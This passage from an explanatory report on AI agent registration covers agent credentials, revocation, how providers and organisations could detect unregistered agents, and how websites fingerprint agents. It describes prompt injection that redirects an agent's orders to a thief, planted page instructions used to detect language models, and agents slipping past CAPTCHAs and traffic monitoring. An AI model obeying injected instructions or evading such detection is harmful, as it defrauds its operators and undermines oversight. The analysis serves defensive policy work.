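A compute provider could spare operators much of this work by issuing the credential itself. When the furniture maker orders a server, it would give the provider its agent's registry number. The provider would check that the entry is active and names the same firm as the account. As the server starts, software on it would generate a key pair, and the provider would sign a certificate containing the public key, the machine's identifier and the registry number. The agent could present this certificate to suppliers, who would check the provider's signature. The certificate might last a day and renew automatically unless the registry suspended the entry.

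Cloud companies already do most of this for "workloads", the programs and machines that customers run. Many use SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each workload a name and a short-lived credential. In April 2026 Google Cloud announced identities of this type for agents. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said companies would be able to trace and audit the permissions linked to each agent's ID, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

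Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* explains that Google gives an agent a SPIFFE name and a certificate when a customer deploys the agent. Each certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically. The agent's tokens for Google's own services work only with its certificate, so a thief can't use a stolen token elsewhere. An agent can also get a signed token to identify itself to services outside Google's cloud. If the agent is acting for a person, the logs show both identities.

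When Google announced the identities, they were generally available for Agent Runtime, one of its services for hosting agents, and in preview for its wider agent platform, according to Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM*. Customers could already use them in rules that allow or deny access, but a feature that sets hard limits on what an agent can reach was still in preview. Google doesn't check whether agents are listed in a public registry or refuse to host those that aren't.

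These credentials identify a workload, which may not correspond to one agent. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes the certificate as being issued to the agent's container, the package in which its software runs. Google derives the name from the hosting resource, so if the furniture maker deletes its agent and deploys a replacement with identical code, the replacement gets a new name and the firm must grant its permissions again. But the firm could rewrite the agent's instructions so that it answers customers' emails instead of buying varnish, and the name would stay the same as long as the hosting resource did.

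A rented server makes the problem worse because the customer can run any number of agents on it, or none. The provider can vouch for the account, the machine, and perhaps the software the machine loaded at startup, but it usually can't tell how many agents share the certificate or what they have been told to do.

That is still useful for a registration rule, because a supplier with a complaint could use the certificate to find the provider, and the provider could find the customer. The registry entry would have to cover everything the customer runs under that certificate, but this is easier to enforce than requiring a certificate for each agent.

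### Hardware attestation

The provider's certificate relies on the provider to report truthfully what it started. Hardware attestation gives evidence from the chip itself. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. As the machine starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded. To check the machine, a verifier sends it a random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of software it has approved.

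If the hashes match, the machine is running that software on a genuine chip, assuming nobody has extracted the chip's key. A customer using confidential computing could therefore prove that it was running a particular approved harness without showing the provider any of its data.

Attesting that a machine runs an approved harness doesn't show what the agent will do, because the same harness can be used to order varnish or commit fraud, depending on its instructions. Attestation also doesn't show who is renting the machine. It covers only the machine that was checked, so an agent that calls a model elsewhere would need a second attestation for the model. Someone would have to update the list of approved hashes with every new software version. A customer who wanted to hide an agent could install a general-purpose operating system, attest to that truthfully and start the agent afterwards.

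Many commercially available server chips support attestation, but it is optional, and none of the registration schemes described so far requires it from compute providers. NIST says many people expect cloud hosting to offer agents better security, partly because it can use protections built into the hardware, while agents on laptops will remain common.

### NIST's design tenets

NIST has started to describe what a complete system should achieve, without choosing one of these technologies. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on October 27, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and the system should log its actions in a form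 the agent can't alter.

Under the tenets, an agent would bring in a human when the stakes are high. NIST's August post warns against doing this too often, because people who see constant requests for approval start clicking "allow" without reading them. If the furniture maker's owner approves forty routine orders a day, they will probably approve the next one without reading it.

The tenets are voluntary, and NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet them. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST plans to build demonstrations and then publish a practice guide. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration project as planned. The project will do little for compute providers at first, because its first phase excludes untrusted external agents.

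### SAGA, a protocol for agents that contact each other

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested SAGA, a complete system in which agents register, authenticate each other and obey limits set by their owners. They call its central registry the Provider, although it doesn't rent out hardware. They designed SAGA for agents on personal devices, but its methods would also work between the furniture maker's purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent.

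To register, the agent's owner proves their identity through an outside service, which also confirms that they are human. The owner then generates the agent's keys and signs a record of its device, network address and public keys. The registry checks the record and adds its own signature, which the agent can later show to others as proof of registration.

Each owner also writes a contact policy that lists which agents may get in touch and how often they may ask for access. The supplier might allow any agent from the furniture maker ten access requests but give the purchasing agent fifteen. If two rules apply, SAGA uses the more specific one.

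The registry enforces the policy with one-time keys. The supplier's agent generates a batch of key pairs, keeps the private keys and uploads the public ones. When the purchasing agent wants to make contact, the registry checks the policy, gives the purchasing agent one of these public keys and reduces its remaining allowance by one. Each agent then combines its own private key with the other's public key using Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both get the same secret number, which nobody else can compute.

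The supplier's agent uses this secret to encrypt an access token that has an expiry time and a request limit. The purchasing agent attaches the token to each message. When the token runs out, the purchasing agent has to get another one-time key from the registry. The registry doesn't see the conversation, but it can end the relationship by refusing to issue more keys.

The time this adds depends mainly on how often the agent has to contact the registry. If R is the time for a message to reach the registry and return, t is the time for the cryptography, Q is the number of requests each token allows and m is the total number of requests, then

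added time = (R + t) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up to a whole number.

Syros and colleagues measured t at 7 milliseconds. In their tests with agents in Asia and Europe and a registry on the US west coast, SAGA added 165 milliseconds to a task when each token allowed ten requests. That corresponds to one visit to the registry with an R of about 158 milliseconds. For 100 requests at the same distance, the added time would be

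Q = 1: 165 ms × 100 = 16.5 seconds

Q = 10: 165 ms × 10 = 1.65 seconds

Q = 100: 165 ms × 1 = 0.165 seconds.

A larger Q is faster but riskier, because an attacker who takes over the purchasing agent can send up to Q requests before needing the registry again.

SAGA added little delay compared with the time the models took. Two agents working together on an expense report took about 28 seconds, and SAGA accounted for 0.6 percent of that time. For two agents writing a blog post, which took about six minutes, the share was 0.05 percent. The registry took 213 milliseconds to register an agent, but an owner registers each agent only once.

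Syros and colleagues also tried eight attacks on their system. It stopped seven, including attempts to use an expired token, to use a token issued to a different agent and to register a new agent without a human. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token got through until the token expired, as the design allows. The tests show that the software enforces its rules, but not how well it would withstand real attackers, because the design assumes that the identity service reliably recognises humans and that attackers cannot steal users' login details.

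If a registered agent copies itself, the copy can't register separately and has to use the original's keys. The copy can do only what the original could, and both lose access when the owner deactivates the agent. These limits constrain an escaped copy only where the other agents use SAGA.

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor to SAGA. SAGA limits how many requests an agent can receive from each other agent, and MAGIQ also limits how many messages an agent can send and its total across a group. It links each message to the agent that sent it, so if the supplier's agent did something harmful on request, the supplier could prove who had asked. MAGIQ is also designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, which could eventually break the signatures that SAGA and most current systems use. In a draft report, NIST recommends phasing out those signatures from 2030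 and ending their use by 2035, so a registry built now should let operators change to new types of key.

### Stolen keys and slow revocation

A thief who has the furniture maker's private key can sign orders that pass every check. NIST says people often leave API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and an agent that carries them between tools creates more chances for them to leak. Protections such as DPoP help when a thief gets only the token, but not when the thief also gets the private key.

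Once the furniture maker notices the theft, it has to get everyone else to stop accepting the key. In Web Bot Auth, it can only remove the key from its directory and wait. Each receiver keeps using its stored copy of the directory until the copy expires, which takes 24 hours in the draft's example. If the supplier fetched the directory a minute before the furniture maker removed the key, the thief could keep ordering for almost a full day, placing about 1,440 orders at one a minute.

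With a ten-minute limit, there would be time for only about ten. But receivers would have to fetch the directory more often. For an agent service that a million websites deal with, the directory would receive

1,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 12 requests a second with a 24-hour limit

1,000,000 ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 1,700 requests a second with a ten-minute limit.

A large company could easily manage the higher rate. The furniture maker deals with a few dozen suppliers, so it could set a short limit with almost no difficulty.

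| Credential | How to withdraw it | How long a thief may have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth key | Operator removes it from the directory | Until each receiver's copy expires, 24 hours in the draft's example |
| OAuth bearer token | Issuer cancels it | Until it expires, unless the receiver checks with the issuer |
| Google Cloud agent certificate | Customer removes the agent's permissions, or Google stops renewing the certificate | Up to 24 hours with receivers that check only the certificate |
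| SAGA access token | Receiving agent's owner blocks the sender | Until it expires or reaches its request limit, if the receiver does nothing more |

A compute provider that checks the registry only when it starts a job won't notice a later suspension, so it would have to repeat the check while the agent runs. It shouldn't treat a failed lookup as a suspension, though. Similarly, Meunier and Major treat a key's absence from a directory as evidence that the operator withdrew the key only if the directory loads.

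### Valid credentials behind harmful actions

An agent can misuse its own credentials without anyone stealing them. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that the agent reads. For example, a supplier's page might contain hidden instructions for visiting agents to have their orders delivered to a different address. If the furniture maker's agent obeys, its software will sign the altered order as usual, and the varnish will go to a thief even though the signature is valid and the registry entry is correct.

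The consultancy IDMWORKS cites NIST research from January 2025 in which new methods for these attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time in tests. That figure is nearly two years old and doesn't show how current models would do, but it is a reason to give agents limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. Biometric Update reports that NIST considers guardrails insufficient by themselves and wants ordinary software with fixed rules to make access decisions. For example, the supplier could refuse any new delivery address until an employee had confirmed it.

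Signatures don't stop operators from lending out their credentials. Storing the private key in a chip that can't export it would prevent copying, but the operator could still sign requests on a banned friend's behalf. Limiting the number of requests would reduce the harm.

### Receivers that don't check, and requests without signatures

Signing an agent's requests is useful only if websites check the signatures. Small shops have little reason to check while few agents sign, which in turn gives operators little reason to start signing. The large networks that sit in front of many websites can get round this by checking signatures for all of them. Nati Elimelech reports that Amazon's web firewall has verified signatures since November 2025 and lets verified agents through by default. That default is convenient for honest operators, but it treats proof of identity as a reason to trust the agent.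 An attacker could set up a new web address, publish a key and sign every request correctly, so a website should at least check who is behind an address before giving it special treatment.

Most web requests are unsigned. They come from people using ordinary browsers, from old scripts, and from agents whose operators haven't adopted the protocol or don't want them to be recognised. Meunier and Major therefore warn receivers not to conclude anything about the sender from a missing signature. The same applies at a compute provider, where a server without an agent credential may be running an unregistered agent or an ordinary website, such as a furniture maker's.

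## Finding unregistered agents from inside a provider or an organisation

A missing credential proves little, so a compute provider looking for unregistered agents first needs some other sign that a workload (a program or job that a customer runs) is an agent. Organisations have a smaller version of this problem with agents their own staff have set up, and they have more freedom to look for them.

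### What a provider can see without reading customers' content

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses providers' privacy policies and six interviews with providers to work out what cloud companies know about their customers' work. Billing records show which hardware a customer rented and for how long, and are hard for customers to falsify. Providers also track power use and the traffic between machines to keep their data centres running properly, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers don't normally keep or inspect a customer's code and data.

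A provider can learn little about agents from billing records. The furniture maker's loop runs on a small server day and night, but so does its website. For customers who rent GPUs, Heim and colleagues describe "compute accounting", which estimates how many operations a customer could have performed. This estimate sets an upper limit on the number of agents the customer could be serving. On the earlier assumptions, a customer with eight chips could serve at most about 320 agents, but it may be serving none.

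Power use is an even less specific signal. A large training run draws a lot of power steadily, but Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power data alone can't distinguish training from a climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false positive rate for detecting training this way. Agents are probably harder to detect than training, because a model does the same kind of calculation whether an agent or a chatbot is calling it, and the agent's loop uses hardly any power.

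A provider can sometimes spot a likely agent from a machine's configuration, because it knows which of its services the customer has bought and which software image the customer started the machine from. A customer who uses a hosting service built for agents, or starts a server from a ready-made agent package, is probably running an agent. But a customer can also start a server with plain Linux and install the same package afterwards, and the provider would not see that in these records.

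Network traffic is the most informative signal for small servers. Clouds meter the data going in and out, and they need a destination address to deliver it. A server that keeps contacting an inference provider is almost certainly using a model, though it could be using it for several things:

- A chatbot calls the model when a visitor writes something, so its traffic rises and falls with the number of visitors.
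- A batch job, such as summarising a year of invoices overnight, sends a steady stream of requests to the model and then stops.
- An agent tends to alternate. The furniture maker's agent calls the model, fetches a supplier's price list, and calls the model again.

Agents, chatbots and ordinary scripts can all alternate between a model and another system. A chatbot does this when it looks up a customer's order before answering. A script does it when it asks a model to label each incoming email and then files the email, always following the same steps in the same order.

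Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, said at the company's conference in December 2026 that agents produce very different traffic from traditional software. He said they tolerate less delay, need computing power within milliseconds and cause sudden spikes, according to El Español's *AWS se centra en el control de los agentes IA* (2026). These patterns are useful for planning a network, but they are weak evidence that any one customer is running agents, since a shop's website also has a spike when a sale begins.

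A customer can hide the destinations of its traffic by sending everything through a relay, so that the cloud company sees a single encrypted connection. Heim and colleagues point out that disguising a training run makes it less efficient, which could be too expensive when the run costs tens of millions of dollars. Expense is much less of a deterrent for someone running an agent's loop, because a relay costs a few dollars a month.

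Inference providers can see much more. A request from an agent usually includes a machine-readable list of tools and the results of earlier tool calls, and software can count these without anyone reading the text. One possible measure is the number of tool results between one human message and the next. A simple chatbot might have none or one, a batch job often sends single requests with no follow-up, and an agent might have fifty. The count can't clearly separate a chatbot that runs three searches from an agent with a short task, and a harness could label its own automatic messages as human ones. It is still a much better signal than anything a GPU cloud gets from its meters.

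To learn more, the host of a rented machine would need to inspect its running programs or the data in its memory. Heim and colleagues say providers access customer data without permission only when they need to keep the service working or the law compels them. If the customer uses confidential computing, the provider may be unable to inspect the machine's programs or memory. Chips have built-in counters for operations and memory use, but Ansari warns that chipmakers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. The counters also can't show what the calculations are for.

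### Tests of workload classifiers

Heim and colleagues use "workload classification" to mean sorting customers' jobs into types based on technical measurements. Their categories for AI jobs are designing a model, training it, refining it and running it for users. They expected large training runs in 2024 to stand out because these runs used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, exchanged data between chips in regular patterns and had little contact with the internet.

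Agents and chatbots both fall into the last category, running a model for users, so a GPU cloud that sorted every job correctly into these four types would still not know which customers had agents.

Workload classifiers have performed well on the problems researchers chose to test. The MIT Supercloud Dataset contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it reached 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Other studies, some using only power data, had similar results with other kinds of high-performance computing.

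Heim and colleagues doubt that the classifiers would be this accurate in a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and they tested only a few hardware set-ups. A 5 percent error rate may also be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Ansari adds that researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when a customer spreads a job across several providers.

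A test of agent detection would have to be different. Researchers could run the same model on the same chips for agents, chatbots and batch jobs, and give the classifier only the measurements a provider already has. They could also pay some participants to avoid detection. They should report missed agents and false positives separately, because overall accuracy is misleading when agents are rare. If one workload in a thousand is an unregistered agent, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate.

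Such a test would also go out of date. Heim and colleagues expect the technical signature of training to change as algorithms and hardware improve. An agent's signature could change faster, because a harness is ordinary software that its developer may update every week.

Classifiers look more useful for checking what customers say. In the process that Heim and colleagues outline, the provider asks large customers what they will use the hardware for, compares the answer with an automated classification of the workload, and follows up if the two disagree or the classification is uncertain. This would strengthen any declaration about agents that a GPU cloud might require. The provider would question a customer who declared a weather simulation while its chips appeared to be serving a model, but a customer who admitted to running a model and falsely called it a chatbot would probably pass.

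### Comparing what is running with the registry

Inside an organisation, the usual procedure is to list the running agents, compare the list with the registry and investigate any differences. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends this comparison. Six agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued the guidance jointly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* lists the agencies, which include the US National Security Agency.

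The guidance advises giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a trusted registry of these identities. It also advises organisations to periodically reconcile the registry with "the live set of agents" and deny access to any agent or key not in the registry. These recommendations are not legally binding. The part about identity is mainly for agent developers, and it does not recommend that compute providers check their customers.

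Suppose the furniture maker has grown and now has an IT manager. To list the firm's running agents, the manager would look at the servers and scheduled jobs in its cloud accounts, the keys and service accounts in its login system, the inference provider's bill and the software on staff laptops. Each source will miss some agents. For example, the bill shows every key that called the provider's model, but not an agent that runs on a downloaded model.

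The manager then matches each agent to a registry entry, preferably by its key or certificate. Names are less reliable; according to the guidance, attackers publish malicious agents under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

Suppose the manager finds 14 apparent agents and the registry has 13 entries, ten of which match. Of the four agents without entries, one is a salesperson's experiment, one is a registered agent that got a new key, one is an ordinary script that calls a model, and one is something nobody recognises. Of the three leftover entries, one lists the old key of the agent that got a new one, one belongs to an agent that the firm retired without closing its entry, and one belongs to an agent in a cloud account the manager forgot to check. The manager now has one agent to register, several records to correct and one agent that needs urgent attention.

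How often the manager checks matters a lot, because many agents run only briefly. A week has 10,080 minutes. If the manager takes one snapshot at a random moment each week, an agent that runs once for ten minutes has a chance of

10 ÷ 10,080 ≈ 0.1 percent

of appearing in it. With hourly snapshots the chance rises to about 17 percent. A log that records every program as it starts would catch all of them, but somebody has to search the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents' logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured. It also notes that agents may start sub-agents that their operators can't always see.

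Denying access to unlisted agents avoids some of this work. If the furniture maker's stock database accepts only listed keys, an unlisted agent can't use it, even if the manager hasn't noticed the agent. This fails if the salesperson gives the agent their own password.

A compute provider can't copy this rule for its whole business, because refusing to run anything without a registry entry would shut out every website and payroll system along with the unregistered agents. The provider could apply the rule without a detector to services meant only for agents, such as a hosted agent platform. But an operator with something to hide would use general-purpose servers, and the provider would need a detector to find agents there.

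### Discovery tools for accounts that the owner has connected

Software companies now sell tools that do part of the listing. On August 31, AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry, a private catalogue of the agents and tools within one organisation, generally available. The preview that AWS (2026) announced in April let teams add entries by hand, and a catalogue filled in that way will miss agents that staff forgot or never mentioned.

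On December 1, AWS announced Continuum for agents, a tool for finding unregistered agents. According to AiSeek's *AWS Opens a Gated Preview of Continuum for Agents Across Four Regions* (2026), it inventories a customer's agents without requiring the customer to label them, register them or change any code. For each agent, it reports the model, software framework, tools and identity the agent uses, and flags permissions that look too broad. It can also add agents running on one of AWS's container services to the customer's Agent Registry.

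The tool is meant to search Microsoft's and Google's clouds too, as Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* also reports. El Español adds that the preview is available in four regions and only to authorised customers. AiSeek's account gives no results from the tool's use, so it is unclear how many agents the tool misses or how often it mistakes an ordinary script for one.

Techzine's *MuleSoft Agent Fabric now detects agents wherever they are* describes a similar product from Salesforce, with scanners that search platforms such as Salesforce's own Agentforce, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Salesforce says the scanners identify running agents within minutes. Automatic discovery is easiest on platforms like these, which exist partly to host agents, because a scanner can get much of what it needs by querying the platform. For an agent that a company built itself, somebody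 has to enter its web address.

These tools search only the accounts that their owner has connected. They can help the furniture maker find the salesperson's experiment if it runs in the firm's cloud account, but not if the salesperson paid for a server with a personal card. A fraudster will not connect an account, so the tools, like a registry, are useful for dealing with careless operators.

An organisation can find more agents by controlling how its staff reach models. El Español describes another AWS product, Bedrock Gateway, which links each model request to a person or application and can block the request before the model runs. If the furniture maker sent all its model requests through such a gateway and blocked direct connections to inference providers from its network, an unlisted agent there would either show up in the gateway's records or stop working. An agent that used a downloaded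 model or ran outside the firm's network would still go undetected.

Some evidence suggests that organisations overestimate what they can see. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 82 percent of organisations had unknown agents, while 68 percent were highly confident in their visibility. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 50 percent (82 + 68 − 100) had unknown agents despite being highly confident.

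The survey had a commercial sponsor, and companies in this market benefit when customers worry about hidden agents. The 82 percent is also a share of organisations, not agents, so a firm with one forgotten test agent counts as much as a firm with a thousand. The figure supports the view that unlisted agents are common, but a compute provider can't use it to work out what share of its workloads they make up.

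### How many flags would be right

That share largely determines whether a detector is usable. Suppose a provider has a million workloads, of which 1,000 are unregistered agents. Its detector catches 95 percent of them and has a false positive rate of 1 percent, which sounds good. It would flag

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 unregistered agents

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 legitimate workloads

for a total of 10,940 flags. Only 950 ÷ 10,940, or 8.7 percent, would be right. The detector is wrong about only a small share of the legitimate workloads, but there are 999 of them for every unregistered agent.

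The false positive rate makes an enormous difference:

| False positive rate | Legitimate workloads flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 50,900 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,949 | 49% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 1,050 | about 90% |

If an employee needed half an hour to check each flag, the 10,940 flags would take 5,470 hours, or about a year's work for three people. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the work would take 525 hours. The provider would also have to keep a record of the customers it had cleared, or the next scan would flag most of them again.

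Showing that a detector is this good takes a lot of data. If it flags none of n legitimate workloads, the provider can be 95 percent confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below 0.01 percent, a provider would need to test about 30,000 legitimate workloads with no false flags. A flawless result on 3,000 jobs, roughly the size of the MIT dataset, would show only that the rate was below 0.1 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, about half the flags could be wrong.

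Mistakes in the registry add false flags. Suppose the provider also hosts 50,000 registered agents, and 2 percent of them have entries that no longer match because the operator changed a key or moved to a new account. Comparing the agents with the registry would produce 1,000 mismatches, as many as there are unregistered agents. Preventing these false flags requires accurate entries rather than a better detector.

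A provider could reduce false positives by acting only when two tests flag a workload. If the second test also caught 95 percent of unregistered agents and wrongly flagged 1 percent of legitimate workloads, and the two tests made their mistakes independently, both tests would flag about 900 agents and 100 legitimate workloads. Around 90 percent of the flags would be right. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because an email script that looks like an agent in its network traffic may look like one in its use of the machine for the same reason.

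Searching where agents are common also improves the results. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 workloads at a sandbox host are unregistered agents. The original detector, with its 1 percent false positive rate, would flag 950 of them and 90 of the 9,000 legitimate workloads, so 91 percent of its flags would be right. The same detector could therefore be useful at a specialist host even if it is almost useless across a general cloud.

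### Whether such monitoring would be lawful and affordable

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers several ways for cloud companies to monitor for dangerous uses of AI. The researchers want these methods explored, but they question whether monitoring the content of customers' work on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable, even with better confidential computing. They are also unsure whether the computing patterns of misuse are unusual enough for a provider to notice.

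Sceptics raise several legal objections. Contracts and privacy law restrict what a provider may do with its customers' information. The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what their customers store or transmit, so a rule requiring providers to search every account for agents could conflict with it. European data protection law also limits how companies reuse personal data collected for another purpose, such as billing.

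Technical records can be sensitive even when they exclude content. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some measurements of a customer's machines could reveal details of the customer's data. A list of the addresses a server contacts might show that its owner deals with a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer. Once the provider has such records, a government can demand them. According to Heim and colleagues, US authorities used foreign intelligence law in 2022 to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

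The commercial objection is that monitoring costs money and may drive customers away. Goemans and colleagues say that inspecting content adds significant overhead and that cloud companies would need to coordinate. A bank or drug company may prefer a provider that promises not to monitor its customers, or one in a country with weaker rules, which is also a risk with identity checks.

In reply, Heim and colleagues argue that providers already collect most of the technical data they would need, so using it for oversight would not greatly change how they handle customer information. They want the terms of service to state clearly what data a provider collects and how it uses them. They also limit their scheme to the few customers who use enough hardware to develop the most advanced models, whereas a search for agents would have to include other customers.

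Goemans and colleagues suggest limiting the inspection instead. For customers who use a model hosted by the cloud provider, software could scan requests automatically and keep only those that a very precise classifier marks as a particular kind of misuse. If the customer's use of computing power also jumped, the provider might be justified in examining the relevant logs, provided it could do so without violating privacy. It would not examine them if the activity fitted a verified customer's known purposes.

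This answer is reasonable for the misuse they have in mind, such as developing a pathogen, but less convincing for registration. An unregistered agent may be doing something harmless, such as ordering varnish, and it is hard to justify reading a customer's data only to check whether the agent is registered. The classifier's task is also harder, since harmless and harmful agents make the same kinds of tool requests.

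Supporters can also point out that compute providers are already legally required to detect and report child sexual abuse material, as Heim and colleagues note. But software finds much of that material by comparing files with a database of known images, and no comparable database of unregistered agents could exist.

Goemans and colleagues also respond to the objection that these methods are premature. They argue that safeguards built into AI models may become less effective as people find new ways to increase what the models can do, so governments and companies should prepare other methods before the current ones fail. They don't claim that every method is ready to use. Their argument is a good reason to fund trials with willing customers, but a weaker reason to require monitoring now, when neither the error rates nor the legal limits are clear.

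If a server's traffic looks like an agent's, a less intrusive option is for the provider to send the owner a short message asking for a registry number or an explanation. An honest customer can answer in a few minutes without revealing any data, so even a detector with many false positives would do limited harm. A dishonest customer will say that the server runs a chatbot, so the provider would need other evidence to justify looking further, such as a complaint from a website the agent had visited.

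## Recognising unidentified agents from outside

Before complaining about an agent, a website's operator has to recognise that the visitor was one. Suppose an unknown visitor orders 400 tins of varnish from a supplier and then disputes the payment. The supplier needs to know whether the visitor was an agent, whether the agent was registered, and whose it was. The supplier may be able to identify the visitor as an agent from its records of the visit, but it can't tell from them whether the agent was registered, because a visitor without a credential gives it no registry number to look up, and a registered agent may not have shown its credential. Finding out whose agent it was is harder still, since thousands of people may use the same agent product.

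### What a visit reveals

The simplest evidence is the name that a program gives when it requests a page, though this is easily faked. Some companies' agents give a recognisable name, but an agent that uses Chrome normally gives Chrome's. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built websites with different defences and sent six web agents to them in January and February 2026. They knew what every visitor was because they launched the visits themselves and matched each one to their records through a code unique to the page view. Neither filtering by declared name nor a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that bots should avoid, stopped any of the agents.

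A network address shows whose network a request came from, which helps when an agent connects directly from a data centre. In Fayolle and colleagues' records, 88 percent of ChatGPT Agent's addresses belonged to hosting companies. The share was 1 or 2 percent for the standard cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, because their makers route traffic through home internet connections. An agent that runs on its user's own machine connects from the user's address.

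Browsers also send a list of the encryption methods they support when they set up an encrypted connection, and the contents and order of this list vary between browsers. ChatGPT Agent sent a list that no other visitor sent. Claude for Chrome, an extension that works inside the user's browser, sent only lists that ordinary Chrome also sent.

A page can then read details such as screen size, fonts and time zone from the browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, which would be an odd combination on a home computer. But three agents that ran on the researchers' own machines reported identical details when run on the same Mac.

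All this evidence is weaker when an agent drives an ordinary browser on its user's machine, because the name, address, encryption pattern and most browser details are the user's own. Behaviour is more revealing, at least for now. In Wang and colleagues' tests, people moved the mouse in continuous curves and typed unevenly, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked. Some agents pasted text or filled in whole fields at once, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keystrokes.

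Fast replies suggest that a visitor is software rather than a person, but they don't distinguish AI agents from ordinary bots. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research timed agents they had built and found that they usually answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most of the ordinary bots that attacked their test server also answered within 1.7 seconds.

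Finally, a website can plant an instruction that a person would ignore and a simple bot couldn't understand. If a visitor follows it, a language model is almost certainly reading the page, wherever that model runs. This test can miss agents, because developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

### How well detectors tell agents from people and bots

Wang and colleagues compared seven browsing agents with 56 students. They gave every visitor a private copy of a test website at a random address, so they knew who had produced each record. Each agent made 1,000 visits, split among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum, and the students contributed 546. The researchers trained a classifier on four fifths of the visits and tested it on the rest.

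The F1 score combines the share of each group that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right. The classifier's reported score was 0.82 with browser details alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone, and a perfect 1 with both.

Those scores are for tasks the classifier was trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, and the combined score to between 0.93 and 0.97. The classifier also can't identify an agent that wasn't in its training data.

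The human sample is also small. A fifth of 546 is about 109 visits. By the rule of thumb for detectors that make no errors, a perfect result on that many visits shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 3 percent, so a shop with 10,000 human visitors a day could still wrongly flag nearly 300 of them. Students may also behave differently from, say, people who use a screen reader and no mouse.

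Many existing detectors have only two categories, human and bot, and agents don't fit neatly into either. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Three of the detectors each classified 30 to 39 percent of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth caught every session. After the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors caught every agent, even when the agent replayed recorded human mouse movements.

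Choudhary and colleagues found that their detectors recognised the tool controlling the browser, not anything about how the model reasons. They labelled each session by its source, but the sources were very different. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, while the bot data was simulated from statistical assumptions. A real bot that used the same tool as Claude might therefore have looked like an agent to the detectors.

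*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) tested that harder comparison by having people, rule-following bots and agents do the same tasks on a test shopping site. People made 72 visits, bots 432 and agents 216. Bots and agents with the same tools had identical network patterns. All four classifiers recognised all 24 human visits in the test set, but one labelled 46 bot visits as agents and another labelled 47. If the test set kept the original proportions, it had 144 bot visits, so these two classifiers mislabelled about a third of them. With only 24 human visits, the false positive rate for people could still be as high as 12 percent.

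The distinction matters for registration, because a supplier that can only detect automation would report a simple price-checking script as an unregistered agent.

The defences that websites already use do worse than the researchers' classifiers. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence Fayolle and colleagues tried, including CAPTCHAs. Combining several defences stopped most of the other automated tools. Some agents have modes for avoiding detection, which often made them easier to spot. Wang and colleagues tested the free bot controls from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, and found that they fully blocked only one of seven agents. That agent, Manus, appears in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it declares itself. The test doesn't show how well Cloudflare's paid products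 work.

Most of these agents weren't trying to pass as human. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents become more humanlike, so the high scores may not last.

### Identifying the model and the product

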